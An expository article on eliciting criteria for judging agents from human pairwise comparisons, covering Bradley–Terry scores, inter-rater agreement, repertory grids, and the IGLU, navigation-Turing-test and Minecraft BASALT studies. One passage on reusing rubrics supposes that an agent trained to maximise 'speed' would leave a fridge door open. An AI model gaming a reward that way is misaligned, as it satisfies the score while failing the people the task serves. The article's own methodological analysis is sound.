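# Eliciting evaluation criteria from human pairwise comparisons of agent behaviour

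## What is being asked when people compare two agents?

Eliciting evaluation criteria from pairwise comparisons is a way to find out which qualities people care about in an agent's behaviour. An agent here is a program that takes a series of actions to carry out a task, whether in a game, a simulated home, a web browser or a computer desktop. A human rater sees two agents attempt the same task, picks the better one and explains the choice. Researchers reduce many of these explanations to a list of qualities, which they use to score or train other agents. The psychometrician L. L. Thurstone gave pairwise comparison a scientific basis in 1927, and psychologists have long used it to study attitudes and preferences, but the reliability of the raters' explanations is less settled.

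Suppose two household agents are each told to put a heated apple in the fridge, and both succeed. Agent A takes nine actions. It picks up the apple from the table, carries it to the rubbish bin, turns round, heats it in the microwave and puts it in the fridge. Agent B takes fourteen actions. It looks inside the microwave before using it, heats the apple, shuts the microwave door, makes room on the fridge shelf, puts the apple in and shuts the fridge, and it does nothing a watcher would find strange.

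A trajectory is the full record of what an agent saw and did during one attempt at a task. A rater compares two trajectories and casts a vote for agent A, for agent B or, where the rules allow it, for neither (a tie). The rater may also give a stated reason. One who votes for A might add "it was quicker", and one who votes for B might write "the other one wandered off to the bin". A criterion is a named quality on which agents can be compared, and the criteria behind these two reasons are speed and something like purposefulness. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a definition and a set of permitted scores. *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications* (Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues, 2024) includes a rubric for ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate through text, with tasks such as putting a hot apple in a fridge. A language model drafted the rubric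 as part of a system named AgentEval. One of the rubric's seven criteria, "plan making", is the ability to work out a strategy for the task and has five scores from terrible (0) to excellent (4). Another, "correctness of action", allows only correct or incorrect.

### Why success does not settle the matter

A program that checks only whether a hot apple is in the fridge would give A and B the same mark. Whether that is a defect depends on the task. *Towards better Human-Agent Alignment* (Arabzadeh, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, sorts tasks by what success means. Some tasks have no clear definition of success. A person who asks for a draft email usually intends to edit it, and the draft can be more or less useful without being right or wrong. Other tasks, such as turning on a light, have a clear definition and a single solution. The rest have a clear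 definition but many solutions. For example, a recipe should taste good and perhaps also be cheap to cook, and a joke should be funny and preferably not offensive.

The success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent completes the task, suits the light switch. For the email, we can't count successes until somebody supplies a standard. As with the recipe, we can count successes for the apple, but the count leaves out the bin. Even the light switch is less simple than the taxonomy suggests, since an agent that asks twice for confirmation before switching on the light reaches the one correct end state, but its trajectory is rather irritating.

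How often does this matter in practice? Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, compared agents task by task across five families of benchmarks, ALFWorld among them, and found that success alone produced a tie in about 75% of comparisons. Some of those ties were joint failures. When Diaz also took account of partial progress and of how soon each agent made it, ties fell to roughly 35%. *DetourBench* (2026) supplies a real counterpart to the apple. Its tasks require an agent to look up records and act on them, and an exhaustive search gives the smallest number of accesses that could complete each one. On eight of the 25 tasks all five language models succeeded in all three attempts. On one of the eight, a software check with a minimum of 15 accesses, the models' averages nevertheless ran from 17.0 to 21.7. The most and the least economical model on that task both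 avoided invalid and repeated accesses entirely; the difference lay in legitimate lookups that the task did not need. (The designers chose most of the tasks partly because they separated the models, so eight in 25 is no estimate of how common such cases are.)

A step count cannot replace raters' judgments, because people do not always prefer the agent that takes fewer steps. Diaz's rule favours whichever of two agents makes the same progress sooner, so it would pick agent A. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) had raters compare pairs of successful trajectories by agents that book taxi rides in Chinese and choose the more efficient one. In 22 pairs, the agents differed only in how many tool calls they made, meaning how often they used a software service such as a route search. The votes split evenly, 11 for fewer calls and 11 for more. An extra call may be waste, or it may be the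 check that keeps a booking in line with what the user asked for. A step count cannot distinguish the two, even when raters judge only efficiency and not courtesy or caution.

### What a rater can give back

A comparison can yield an overall vote, a written reason, and a vote on each of several criteria. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) collected all three on one form. Agents attempted tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, and 65 paid workers compared pairs of videos. For each pair, a worker chose the better player overall (left, right or draw), justified the choice in writing, and answered at least one question about concrete achievements and four to seven comparative questions, for instance which player seemed more human-like. The 3,049 completed forms contain 27,905 judgements and 114,070 words of justification, or about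 37 words a form.

Overall votes are the easiest of this material to turn into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each agent one strength score and derives from two scores the probability that one agent beats the other. If agents A and B have strengths a and b on a logarithmic scale, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

and, turned round,

a − b = ln( P / (1 − P) ).

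Two agents of equal strength each have a probability of one half of winning a comparison. If A wins 70 of 100 votes, the estimated gap in strength is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. This estimate is fairly imprecise even if the votes are independent, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.3. Only the gaps between strengths are meaningful, because adding the same number to every agent's strength leaves the probabilities unchanged.

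The model is useful when there are many agents and not every pair has been compared. Suppose B beats a third agent, C, by 60 votes to 40, a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Then the gap between A and C should be about 1.25, and A should win about 78 votes in 100 against C, even though no rater has compared the two. With more agents and uneven numbers of votes, a computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the observed votes most probable. The model also needs a rule for ties, and Han and colleagues count each tie as half a win for each agent.

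All this ranks agents but doesn't show why one of them won. The gap of 0.85 would be the same whether all 70 of A's supporters liked its speed, or 35 liked its speed and 35 disliked the way B rummaged in the fridge. A single score per agent also works only if raters' preferences put the agents in one order. If raters prefer A to B for speed, B to C for tidiness and C to A for safety, no three scores can reproduce that cycle, and the model will give the agents similar scores even though raters prefer each one for a different reason.

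Nor can one tell from a 70–30 split whether the raters had different tastes or were merely guessing. For that, several raters must judge the same pairs. Raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice, flatters them, because two people choosing at random would also coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out, corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

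kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreements. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of raters and with missing answers.

The taxi study illustrates the correction. When a second rater judged 23 pairs that differed only in tool calls, the two raters agreed on 78.3% of them. Kappa was 0.658, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 36%. Given the even split between more calls and fewer, this kappa indicates that the raters agreed to a fair extent on which extra calls were worth making. A tally of calls or votes would not have shown this. A low kappa has more than one possible cause. James lists unclear instructions, poor training and subjectivity,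 and in the kitchen two careful raters may differ simply because one of them is in a hurry.

Stated reasons supply some of what votes leave out. They are the only part of Milani and colleagues' form where raters can raise a quality the researchers had not thought of. No one designing a questionnaire for kitchen robots, for example, would include an item on carrying fruit to the bin. But when a rater doesn't mention a quality, it is hard to tell why. The rater who wrote only "it was quicker" may have missed the detour, seen it and not minded, or minded it a little but cared more about speed. In 37 words, people mention what comes to mind first. Even a sincere reason may not be what led the rater to vote as they did.

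Separate votes on each criterion remove some of this ambiguity, because every rater answers every question. They can also show where an agent is strong or weak. GoUp was the highest-ranked of the competition entries that Milani and colleagues examined closely. In the waterfall task, it came closer than the other programs to the human players' success rate at making waterfalls, but it did poorly on choosing a good location and on picture quality. However, raters can answer only the questions on the form, so if purposefulness is not among them, the data will not show how raters judged it.

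Raters also find it hard to judge the questions separately. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared machine-written survey articles separately on outline, content and references, and their votes on outline and on content favoured the same system 69.4% of the time. *SurveyLens* attributes this to titles and headings influencing the experts' view of the content. But well-organised articles may also have better content, and the rate of agreement alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

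In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared speech on five criteria and also voted overall. Adding up the votes on the five criteria with equal weight predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the criteria are related to the choice, but it does not prove that the list is complete or that the criteria caused the overall vote. Raters who first take a liking to one voice and then favour it on every criterion would produce the same figure.

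### From votes to a rubric

No single kind of answer suffices, then, and the method uses them in sequence. Its starting point is an observation by Arabzadeh and colleagues that people who see two agents side by side tend to explain their preference by naming criteria, as in "the first agent was faster". The steps are these:

1. Compare. Raters see two trajectories for the same task and vote.
2. Explain. Each rater writes down, in free text, the reason for the vote.
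3. Consolidate. Researchers sort the reasons into criteria and write the criteria up as a rubric.
4. Reuse. Raters or programs apply the rubric to agents that were not in the original comparisons.

In the first step, the choice of what to show raters limits the reasons they can give. If one agent fails, most raters will presumably give that as their reason. Han and colleagues therefore paired only successful trajectories, and hid each trajectory's model and action counts from the raters. This leaves raters little to judge except how each agent went about the task. However, a criterion such as recovering gracefully from a hopeless situation will rarely come up when both agents succeed.

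The third step, sorting free-text reasons into a fixed set of categories by a written procedure, is called coding, and it takes the most labour and discretion. "It was quicker", "less dawdling" and "got on with it" all fit easily under speed. "Wandered off to the bin" is harder to place. One coder may file it under speed, because the detour took two actions, another under purposefulness, and a third under hygiene. Each choice leads to a different rubric and can eventually change whether A or B wins. Two people should therefore code the same reasons independently and report their kappa, just as two raters would for votes. High agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the categories match what the raters had in mind.

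In the last step, the rubric is used without the people who supplied it. Raters can use it to score a new agent on its own or to vote on a new pair criterion by criterion. A judge model, which is a language model that compares or scores agents in place of a person, can do either job at a fraction of the cost, and developers can use the resulting scores to train an agent. The wording then matters a good deal, because an agent trained on "speed: completes the task in few actions" has an incentive to leave the fridge door open, since closing it takes another action.

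## Why would a comparison bring out criteria, and what did the first agent studies find?

Psychologists used comparisons to find out how people judge things long before software agents existed. The best-known technique is the repertory grid, which the clinical psychologist George Kelly set out in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955). Kelly wanted to learn which categories a patient used to make sense of other people. The items in a questionnaire come from the psychologist, so he looked for a question that let the patient choose the categories.

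The patient starts by naming real people who fit a list of roles, such as a teacher they liked or the most successful person they know. The interviewer picks three of the names and asks for an important way in which two of the people are alike but differ from the third. The patient might answer that two are easygoing and the third is ambitious. Kelly called such a pair of opposites a construct. The patient then marks everyone else on the list who is easygoing, and the interviewer picks another three names to get the next construct. The marks form a grid, which in Kelly's book has 19 people along the top and 22 constructs down the side. If a patient marks exactly the same people as "easygoing" and as "kind", the interviewer can infer that the two words probably stand for one category.

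In 1951 David Hunt, then a student at Ohio State University, where Kelly taught, tested whether people would produce the same constructs again. He asked them about one set of acquaintances and, a week later, about another. Roughly 70% of the constructs came up both times. Most constructs therefore depended on the person making the comparison and not on the three acquaintances being compared, although a sizeable minority depended on the acquaintances or the day.

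This is encouraging for eliciting criteria for agents, because it suggests that people can name their own categories once they have a concrete contrast to describe. But Kelly asked only for a difference, whereas a rater of agents has to name a difference that made one agent better. Raters therefore have no reason to mention a quality on which both agents are equally good or equally bad. Kelly also asked for both ends of each construct, because the opposite a person has in mind is not always the one in the dictionary. One rater who writes "it was quicker" may be contrasting quick with slow, and another may be contrasting quick with careful. The first will presumably always welcome more speed, while the second will welcome it only up to a point. A rubric that records just "speed" loses this distinction. Asking raters what the other agent was instead of quick would keep it, and would add only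 one line to the form.

### Judging one option or two

Kelly's technique assumes that the categories exist before the interview and that comparison brings them out. Experiments on consumer choice give some reason to think that comparison does more than this. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and to say what they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 on average against $19. Among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more, $24 on average against $20.

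Hsee called the first condition joint evaluation and the second separate evaluation, and explained the reversal by how easy each attribute is to judge on its own. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so a student who sees only one dictionary can make little use of the number. The number becomes the main thing to know when the student also sees a dictionary with twice as many entries. Students can judge a torn cover without a comparison because everyone knows that a cover should be whole.

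The kitchen agents of the previous section differ in much the same way. Agent B took fourteen actions to heat an apple and put it in the fridge. A rater who has just watched agent A do it in nine will probably think fourteen is a lot, but a rater who has seen only agent B will have no opinion. Agent A's visit to the rubbish bin is more like the torn cover, since it looks odd even to someone who watches A alone. If Hsee's account carries over, raters who see one agent at a time will complain about the bin, and raters who see both will mention speed more often. "The first agent was faster" is the stock example of a reason that comparison reveals, but comparison may also inflate the importance of such reasons.

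Comparison may therefore change the criteria as well as reveal them, and the size of the change matters to anyone who plans to reuse the rubric. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in *Distinction Bias* (2004) that people who look at options side by side tend to overestimate how much the differences will matter once they have only one. A household with a single kitchen agent has no other agent to compare it with and may never notice that it takes five extra actions.

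Separate evaluation can give the less accurate answer. The larger dictionary really does contain more entries, and the students who saw it alone undervalued it because they had nothing to compare it with. Which condition is appropriate depends on who will use the criteria. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent sees both, as did the students who compared the dictionaries. A user mostly sees only one, although months of use provide some basis for comparison. Researchers could measure the effect fairly easily by showing pairs of trajectories to some raters and single trajectories to others, asking both groups to explain how well the agent did, and counting how often each criterion appears.

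### Tracing the claim about agents

Arabzadeh and colleagues developed AgentEval, a system in which a language model proposes the criteria. In the earlier of their two papers, they write that their previous research on assistive agents had suggested that side-by-side preference is the "most optimal" way to obtain human judgments. They add that people can then justify their choice by criteria, for example speed or that the second agent "moves more naturally".

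In the later paper, Arabzadeh and colleagues call pairwise preference one of the best forms of assessment instead of the best, but they write that people "tend to" suggest criteria, where the earlier paper said only that people could. The second agent in the example now "converses more naturally", where before the example was about how it moved. Because moving and conversing are quite different abilities, the change suggests that the examples are illustrations and not quotations from raters.

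For this claim, both papers cite *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on the 2022 round of the IGLU competition. The competition ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In its building task, an "architect" describes a structure of coloured blocks in writing, and an agent acting as "builder" tries to build it in a Minecraft-like world, within a zone 11 blocks long, 11 wide and 9 high.

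The retrospective does not support the claim. Kiseleva and colleagues rank the builders by an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of the agent's block changes that were correct with the proportion of the required changes that it made. They also use automatic scores to rank entries in a separate task on asking clarifying questions. They report no human comparisons of agents and no reasons from raters. *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022), the proposal for that year's competition, had announced a human evaluation as the final evaluation of the contestants' agents, although its section on metrics lists only automatic scores.

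The citation has two plausible explanations. It may be a slip between neighbouring entries, since both reference lists also contain the report on the 2021 round, which does describe a side-by-side comparison by people. Or Arabzadeh and colleagues may have had unpublished results in mind. Several of them, including Arabzadeh, also worked on *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which describes a human evaluation of the 2022 agents and came out after both AgentEval papers. They may well have read raters' comments before writing that comparison brings out criteria. Either way, the evidence for the claim has to come from these two evaluations. Neither can show that pairwise comparison is the best way to collect judgments, because neither compared it with an alternative such as rating one agent at a time.

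### Paired videos in 2021

Of the two evaluations, the one from 2021 is closer to the set-up in the claim. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers compared the two leading teams' agents after the main contest. Each agent started with a partly built structure and the dialogue that had led to it, and had to carry out the last instruction in the dialogue. Three judges, who did not know which agent was which, read the instruction, watched a video of each agent's response and voted for the agent that had performed better.

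The winner of the automatic ranking, from the team Hybrid Intelligence, received an average vote rate of 0.88. It had won that ranking narrowly, with a completion score of 0.365 against 0.34 for the other team, NeuroAI. The report does not give the number of video pairs, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the 0.88.

Kiseleva and colleagues also report a "Krippendorff's disagreement score of 0.56", which is ambiguous. If 0.56 is Krippendorff's alpha, it indicates moderate agreement. If it is the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, alpha is 1 − 0.56, or 0.44. Under either reading, the judges mostly made the same choice. With votes split 88 to 12, two judges voting at random in those proportions would agree on about 79% of pairs (0.88² + 0.12²), so an alpha of 0.56 implies that the judges actually agreed on about 91% of pairs, and an alpha of 0.44 implies about 88%.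 Alpha looks modest because it measures improvement over chance, and chance agreement is already high when votes are this lopsided.

Hybrid Intelligence built the winning agent by starting with one that acts at random and improving its choice of colours. A classifier picked out the colours mentioned in the dialogue, and the agent usually chose one of them when selecting a block. NeuroAI's agent was far more elaborate. It predicted the target structure from the text, and a trained policy then chose actions to build it. If the judges saw the agents as the teams describe them, they overwhelmingly preferred the one that moved at random but used the right colours, which raises the question of what they liked about it.

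Natural movement seems an unlikely reason for that preference. Perhaps the right colours were easy to see, or the other agent did very little. The automatic score does not help explain the preference, because a flaw in it favoured the same kind of agent. The 2021 contest scored each agent on its best moment in an attempt, and in the proposal for the following year Kiseleva and colleagues acknowledge that this rewarded uniformly random behaviour. They switched to scoring the final state of the blocks. The 2021 report describes the judges' votes as confirming the automatic result, but the two could have agreed for unrelated reasons. The report does not include the judges' reasons, which might have settled this.

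### Live games with the 2022 agents

For the 2022 agents, the organisers replaced videos with live play. They built Greenlands, a platform that connects the agents to a Minecraft server so that paid workers recruited online can play with them. The player is the architect, who flies around the world, looks at the target structure and types an instruction. The agent then acts until it ends its turn or runs out of steps. The two alternate until the player declares the structure complete or decides that the agent cannot recover.

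Each player played one game with each of two agents, in random order and without knowing the agents' identities. Both games had the same starting blocks and the same target. Afterwards the player chose the better agent and commented on the behaviour of each. Mohanty and colleagues collected 45 such pairs of games, using three agents. Brain Agent had won the 2022 contest, MHB-Pegasus had come second, and MHB, the organisers' own baseline, served as a control.

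| Agent | Automatic score (F1) | Preferred in | Against Brain Agent | Against MHB | Against MHB-Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 | – | 7 of 13 | 10 of 17 |
| MHB (baseline) | 0.150 | 15 of 28 | 6 of 13 | – | 9 of 15 |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 | 7 of 17 | 6 of 15 | – |

Brain Agent ranks first in both human preferences and automatic scores. Mohanty and colleagues see this as a correlation between the two, but warn that the result may not generalise. Second and third place are reversed between the two rankings. MHB-Pegasus is the baseline with a better language module, which raised the automatic score from 0.150 to 0.178, but players preferred the baseline by nine games to six.

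These results are what one might expect if players had no preference among the three agents. Brain Agent's 17 wins in 30 amount to 57%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 73%, so players could clearly dislike it or clearly prefer it. The interval for the baseline's nine wins in 15 is wider, at about 36% to 80%, and two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven roughly six times in ten. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all 45 votes puts Brain Agent about 0.42 above MHB-Pegasus and the baseline about 0.34 above it, but the interval for the larger gap runs from about −0.4 to 1.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 17 in 30, the organisers would have needed about 440 games for Brain Agent. The votes agree with the automatic score on first place and reverse second and third, but there are too few of them to show whether the automatic ranking was right.

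The live format has advantages and drawbacks that vote counts don't reflect. A player who wrote the instruction knows what it meant, whereas the judges in 2021 had to interpret somebody else's. This matters because building instructions are often unclear. The people asked to carry out the 8,136 instructions in the competition's main dataset marked 1,056 of them, or 13%, as ambiguous. When three people rechecked 100 of the instructions, their agreement was only "fair" by Krippendorff's measure. But a player can instruct the two agents differently, so a vote may partly reflect which agent got the clearer instructions. Players also met the agents one after the other, so they had to compare the second with their memory of the first. In Hsee's terms, this is somewhere between joint and separate evaluation.

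### The players' complaints

The players' comments are the closest either evaluation comes to stated reasons. Mohanty and colleagues found three main concerns, all of which applied to every agent: responsiveness to commands, precision in carrying out actions, and compliance with instructions. Speed and natural movement were not among the main concerns.

Twelve comments appear in the paper, four for each agent, which the organisers chose as representative and lightly edited. Three of the twelve, one per agent, describe an agent that hardly acted at all. Others concern blocks of the wrong colour, blocks in the wrong place, or an agent that followed the first instruction and then started building and breaking at random. Movement does come up. One player noted that Brain Agent could get around the structure, and another that the baseline was incapable of turning. But these remarks are about whether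 the agent could move, and none is about whether it moved naturally. (The platform would have made naturalness hard to judge in any case, because each agent ran in a separate simulator with slightly different physics and Greenlands copied the results into Minecraft.)

This is weak evidence against the claim that comparison brings out reasons such as speed. No agent completed its task, and a player whose agent ignores every command has no reason to comment on its speed. Better agents might well have drawn the comments that Arabzadeh and colleagues describe. The three concerns are also the organisers' own summary, and they report no written coding procedure, no counts and no measure of agreement between coders. The boundaries between the concerns are not obvious either, since an agent that receives a command and does nothing could be called unresponsive or non-compliant.

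A more basic difficulty is that the organisers of the 2022 evaluation asked players for feedback on each agent's behaviour, not for the reasons behind their votes. None of the twelve published comments mentions the other agent, and nearly all describe faults that anyone would recognise on seeing the agent alone, like the torn cover of the dictionary. Perhaps players would have written about relative qualities if the form had asked why the winner was better. The 2021 evaluation put agents side by side but published no reasons.

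The comments are still useful because they show that players cared about where the agent built, which the automatic score doesn't measure. Before computing F1, the scoring program shifts the agent's changes to the position where they best overlap with the target, so an agent that builds the right shape in the wrong place can still score well. One player complained that MHB-Pegasus ignored the requested locations and kept building in the middle. Another complained that the baseline had put three red blocks on the wrong side of the grid. "In the right place" would be an obvious criterion for a builder's rubric, but one could not have found it from either the F1 scores or the votes.

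Mohanty and colleagues call for finer response options, including a neutral answer for players who have no clear preference. The players had to pick a winner even when both agents had been useless. Forced guesses pull every win rate towards one half. Suppose that half of the 30 votes on Brain Agent came from players who had no preference and split evenly. The other half would then have favoured Brain Agent by about 63% to 37%. The published figure of 57% would understate their preference for it and hide the 15 players who had none. Allowing ties would have separated the two groups, and undecided players would not have had to pick a winner without a reason.

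## Which criteria do people name when they watch two agents?

The IGLU players commented on each agent separately, so their remarks do not explain why one agent beat the other. Two 2023 studies, both with Stephanie Milani of Carnegie Mellon University as first author, asked raters to explain their choice between two agents. In one, raters watched two characters run across a map in a video game and said which moved more like a human. In the other, they watched two players attempt a job in Minecraft, such as building a house, and said which did better. Raters gave quite different reasons in the two studies, partly because they were asked different questions and partly because they watched different things on screen.

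### A Turing test for running across a map

Sam Devlin and colleagues introduced the Human Navigation Turing Test in 2021. A rater watches two short videos side by side, each showing a character in a 3D combat game running to a target. A person controls one character and an AI agent controls the other. The rater must say which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world", explain why in writing, and rate their certainty on a five-point scale. An agent passes if raters can't tell it from the person. Devlin and colleagues tested two agents, and raters could usually pick out the human.

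In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) built a third agent, meant to improve on the older two. All three learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. The older agents earned 1 point for reaching the target and a little for getting closer to it. They lost 1 point for dying (a character can fall off the map) and 0.01 points for every step. This reward teaches an agent to arrive quickly, but moving gracefully or absurdly on the way doesn't affect its score.

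The designers looked at examples of the older agents' behaviour and picked out three faults. The agents swung the camera about or turned suddenly, they often ran into walls, and they sometimes moved more slowly than expected. The new agent's reward has a penalty for each fault:

- Sharp camera turns: a penalty whenever the camera angle changes by more than a set threshold.
- Wall collisions: 0.05 points for each collision.
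- Slow movement: 0.01 points for any step that covers less than 220 map units.

The penalty for a collision therefore equals that for five extra steps, or about a second of play, so a slightly longer route around a wall is worthwhile. The designers also gave the agent six turning angles on each side, up from three in the older agents, so that it could steer more finely.

The designers chose these penalties after inspecting the older agents themselves. They did this before any rater had seen the new agent, and so before anyone had coded the raters' reasons, which means the new agent was not trained on criteria collected from those raters.

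Milani and colleagues recruited 50 online raters for each of the two older agents and 92 for the new one, and each rater judged six pairs of videos. The median rater identified the human in five of the six pairs for either older agent, but in only three for the new agent, which is what guessing would produce. An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the median rater's accuracy included one half, and only the new agent passed. Raters' median certainty was the same for the new agent as for one of the older agents and somewhat lower than for the other, so certainty was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Experience with video games did not predict accuracy.

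The new agent passed with an interval of 0.50 to 0.50, which looks more exact than it is because a rater's score can only be a multiple of one sixth. When Milani and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 of the 92 raters at random, the interval averaged 0.44 to 0.63. The rule also makes it easier for small studies to pass, since fewer raters give a wider interval, although here the agent that passed had faced the most raters. I am more concerned about the videos. Everyone who judged a given agent saw the same six pairs, so the interval accounts for variation between raters but not between clips, and another clip might have shown a collision that gave the agent away.

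The new agent also differs from its immediate predecessor in four ways (the three penalties and the finer steering), so the result cannot show which of them fooled the raters.

### Sorting the reasons

Two coders sorted a sample of the raters' explanations from the comparisons with the new agent and with its predecessor, the "hybrid" agent. One coder proposed a first list of categories based on earlier work. The two coded five explanations together, then coded a sample of 53 separately, discussed their disagreements, refined the definitions and repeated this until the list was stable. For the main analysis, they drew three explanations from each rater and discarded those that were ambiguous or fitted no category. That left 395 explanations, and both coders coded 99 of these as a check.

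Each code records the category, whether the remark concerns the more or the less human-like video, and whether the quality is present (plus) or lacking (minus). For example, one rater wrote that the character in video B ran in straight lines and went where he needed to go, while the one in video A ran in circles and into objects. The coders gave B a plus for smoothness and goal-directedness. They gave A a minus for goal-directedness, because of the circles, and for collision avoidance.

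The table lists the six categories and Cohen's kappa on the 99 responses. The last two categories have no direction, so each has only one kappa.

| Category | What the remarks are about | Kappa, quality present | Kappa, quality lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of movement | Fluid or jerky motion, straight or zigzag paths, camera handling | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Goal-directedness | Whether the character seems to know where it is going | 0.78 | 0.63 |
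| Collision avoidance | Running into things or steering round them | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Environment receptivity | Keeping to paths, exploring, collecting useful items | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Intuition | A feeling that the rater cannot pin down | 0.87 | – |
| Self-reference | Likeness to how the rater plays or moves | 1.00 | – |

Milani and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.84 on the first sample and 0.78 on the later one (though the ten values in the table average 0.80). The later figure is more informative because the coders had worked out their definitions on the first sample. They agreed more on praise than on complaints, perhaps because some complaints fit more than one criterion. For example, they filed "running in circles" under goal-directedness, but the definition of smoothness covers zigzagging, so another pair of coders could easily have put it there. When the two coders disagreed,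 they picked one of their answers at random, since neither coder was more likely to be right about an ambiguous sentence.

Smoothness was by far the most common category. It made up about 40% of the codes for behaviour that raters thought human-like and about 49% of those for behaviour that they did not. Environment receptivity and goal-directedness were the other two main categories. The percentages are shares of codes, not raters, because one response can contain several codes.

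The coding rules affected these figures. Smoothness covers the camera, the path and the gait, so a developer who learns that half of all complaints concern smoothness still does not know which of the three to fix. When two categories applied, the coders chose the more specific one, so a response about a character steering round a crate counted only under collision avoidance, which lowers the count for goal-directedness. The coders also discarded responses that fitted no category, so a criterion missing from the list would not appear in the final counts. They discarded only around 7% of responses, if every rater contributed three, but a new criterion would most likely have turned up in those.

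Two stock examples of a stated reason are that one agent was faster and that it moved more naturally. None of these coders' six categories is about speed, possibly because the agents took about equally long to reach the target, or because people do not regard speed as especially human. The coders' instructions give the word "natural" as a sign of intuition, the category for raters who sense a difference but can't say what it is. On this view, "it moves more naturally" is closer to a verdict than to a criterion, and somebody would have to ask the rater what looked natural before it could go into a rubric.

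The coding also showed that raters disagreed about whether smooth movement suggests a human or a machine. Raters who identified the human in at least five of six pairs more often described it as human, while less accurate raters more often described it as a sign of a machine. Both groups mentioned smoothness equally often. Milani and colleagues suggest that the less accurate raters expected an AI agent to move more perfectly than a person.

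The two groups may also differ because they largely watched different videos. At least half of the raters who judged the hybrid agent fall into the accurate group, compared with at most about a quarter of those who judged the new agent. If the new agent ran more smoothly than the human players, the less accurate raters may have described it correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. However, Milani and colleagues found no difference between the two agents in the mix of codes, which counts against this explanation. Whatever the cause, a rubric for human-likeness that simply awards points for smoothness would contradict some of the raters whose comments it was based on.

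Raters disagreed even about what the question meant. One pictured a person in the real world, as the question asked, and objected that anyone who jumped down as far as the character in video A would be badly hurt. Another pictured a person holding a controller, and took a brief bump into a wall as a sign of a human player who had looked away for a moment. When the coders reread the 53 responses in the first sample, they found 11 in which the rater clearly took the question to be about playing a video game and only 2 in which the rater took it to be about moving in the real world. They could not tell for the other 40. Milani and colleagues suspect that earlier questions about experience with games influenced how raters understood this one. They recommend describing the situation that raters should imagine, or asking both versions of the question to make the contrast clear.

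### Four jobs in Minecraft

The Minecraft dataset, *BEDD*, comes from the 2022 BASALT competition. The raters spent 273 hours on their comparisons, or a little over five minutes on each. Milani and colleagues included 17 players: the 13 best entries in the competition, a program trained to imitate human play, a program that acts at random, and two human experts who co-wrote the paper. The two players in a pair always started in the same place in the same world.

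Raters judged players on one of four tasks: looking for a cave; making a waterfall and taking a picture of it; building a pen next to a village house and luring two animals of the same kind into it; or building a house in the style of the village without damaging anything. For each task, the table shows the number of direct questions (about achievements) and comparative questions (about who was better at something) on the form, the average length of the written justifications, and their tone, which a program classified as positive, neutral or negative.

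| Job | Comparisons | Direct questions | Comparative questions | Words per justification | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 1 | 7 | 38.7 | 80% | 14% |
| Waterfall | 682 | 2 | 4 | 38.8 | 76% | 17% |
| Animal pen | 914 | 6 | 4 | 35.9 | 57% | 32% |
| House | 731 | 1 | 7 | 36.8 | 63% | 28% |

All four forms asked which player seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player". The cave and waterfall forms also asked which player moved more efficiently. The other questions were specific to the task, such as which house better matched the style of the village or whether the pen had a gate.

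No program beat the human experts on any question. The answers also help locate a program's weakness, as they did with GoUp's waterfalls. GoUp did poorly at finding caves, but raters thought it searched reasonably well and headed for places where caves were likely. This suggests that its problem was recognising caves rather than exploring. Milani and colleagues also suggest a sanity check on the raters. The program that acts at random should score badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, which it should rarely damage because it accomplishes nothing.

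Milani and colleagues measured only the length and tone of the written justifications, and did not sort them into criteria as the navigation coders did. Raters wrote most positively about the cave and waterfall tasks, which were the two easier ones, presumably because there was more success to describe.

Justifications were more positive in tone for the human experts than for the programs. About 92% were positive when the pair included an expert, against 74% for GoUp and 63% for the random program. The differences among the programs were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the overall votes put GoUp far above the random program. A large gap in votes need not appear in tone, because each justification describes two players and a rater who praises a useless agent's opponent still writes a positive text.

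Milani and colleagues print one randomly chosen justification for each of the four jobs. In three of them, the rater says that one player achieved little or nothing: it went idle, it could not get up the side of a mountain, or it "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". In the fourth, the rater says that the better player built a house but used the wrong type of block. Four examples are very few, but they resemble the IGLU players' complaints about agents that hardly acted. The raters were talking about whether the player could do the job at all, and none of them mentioned smooth movement.

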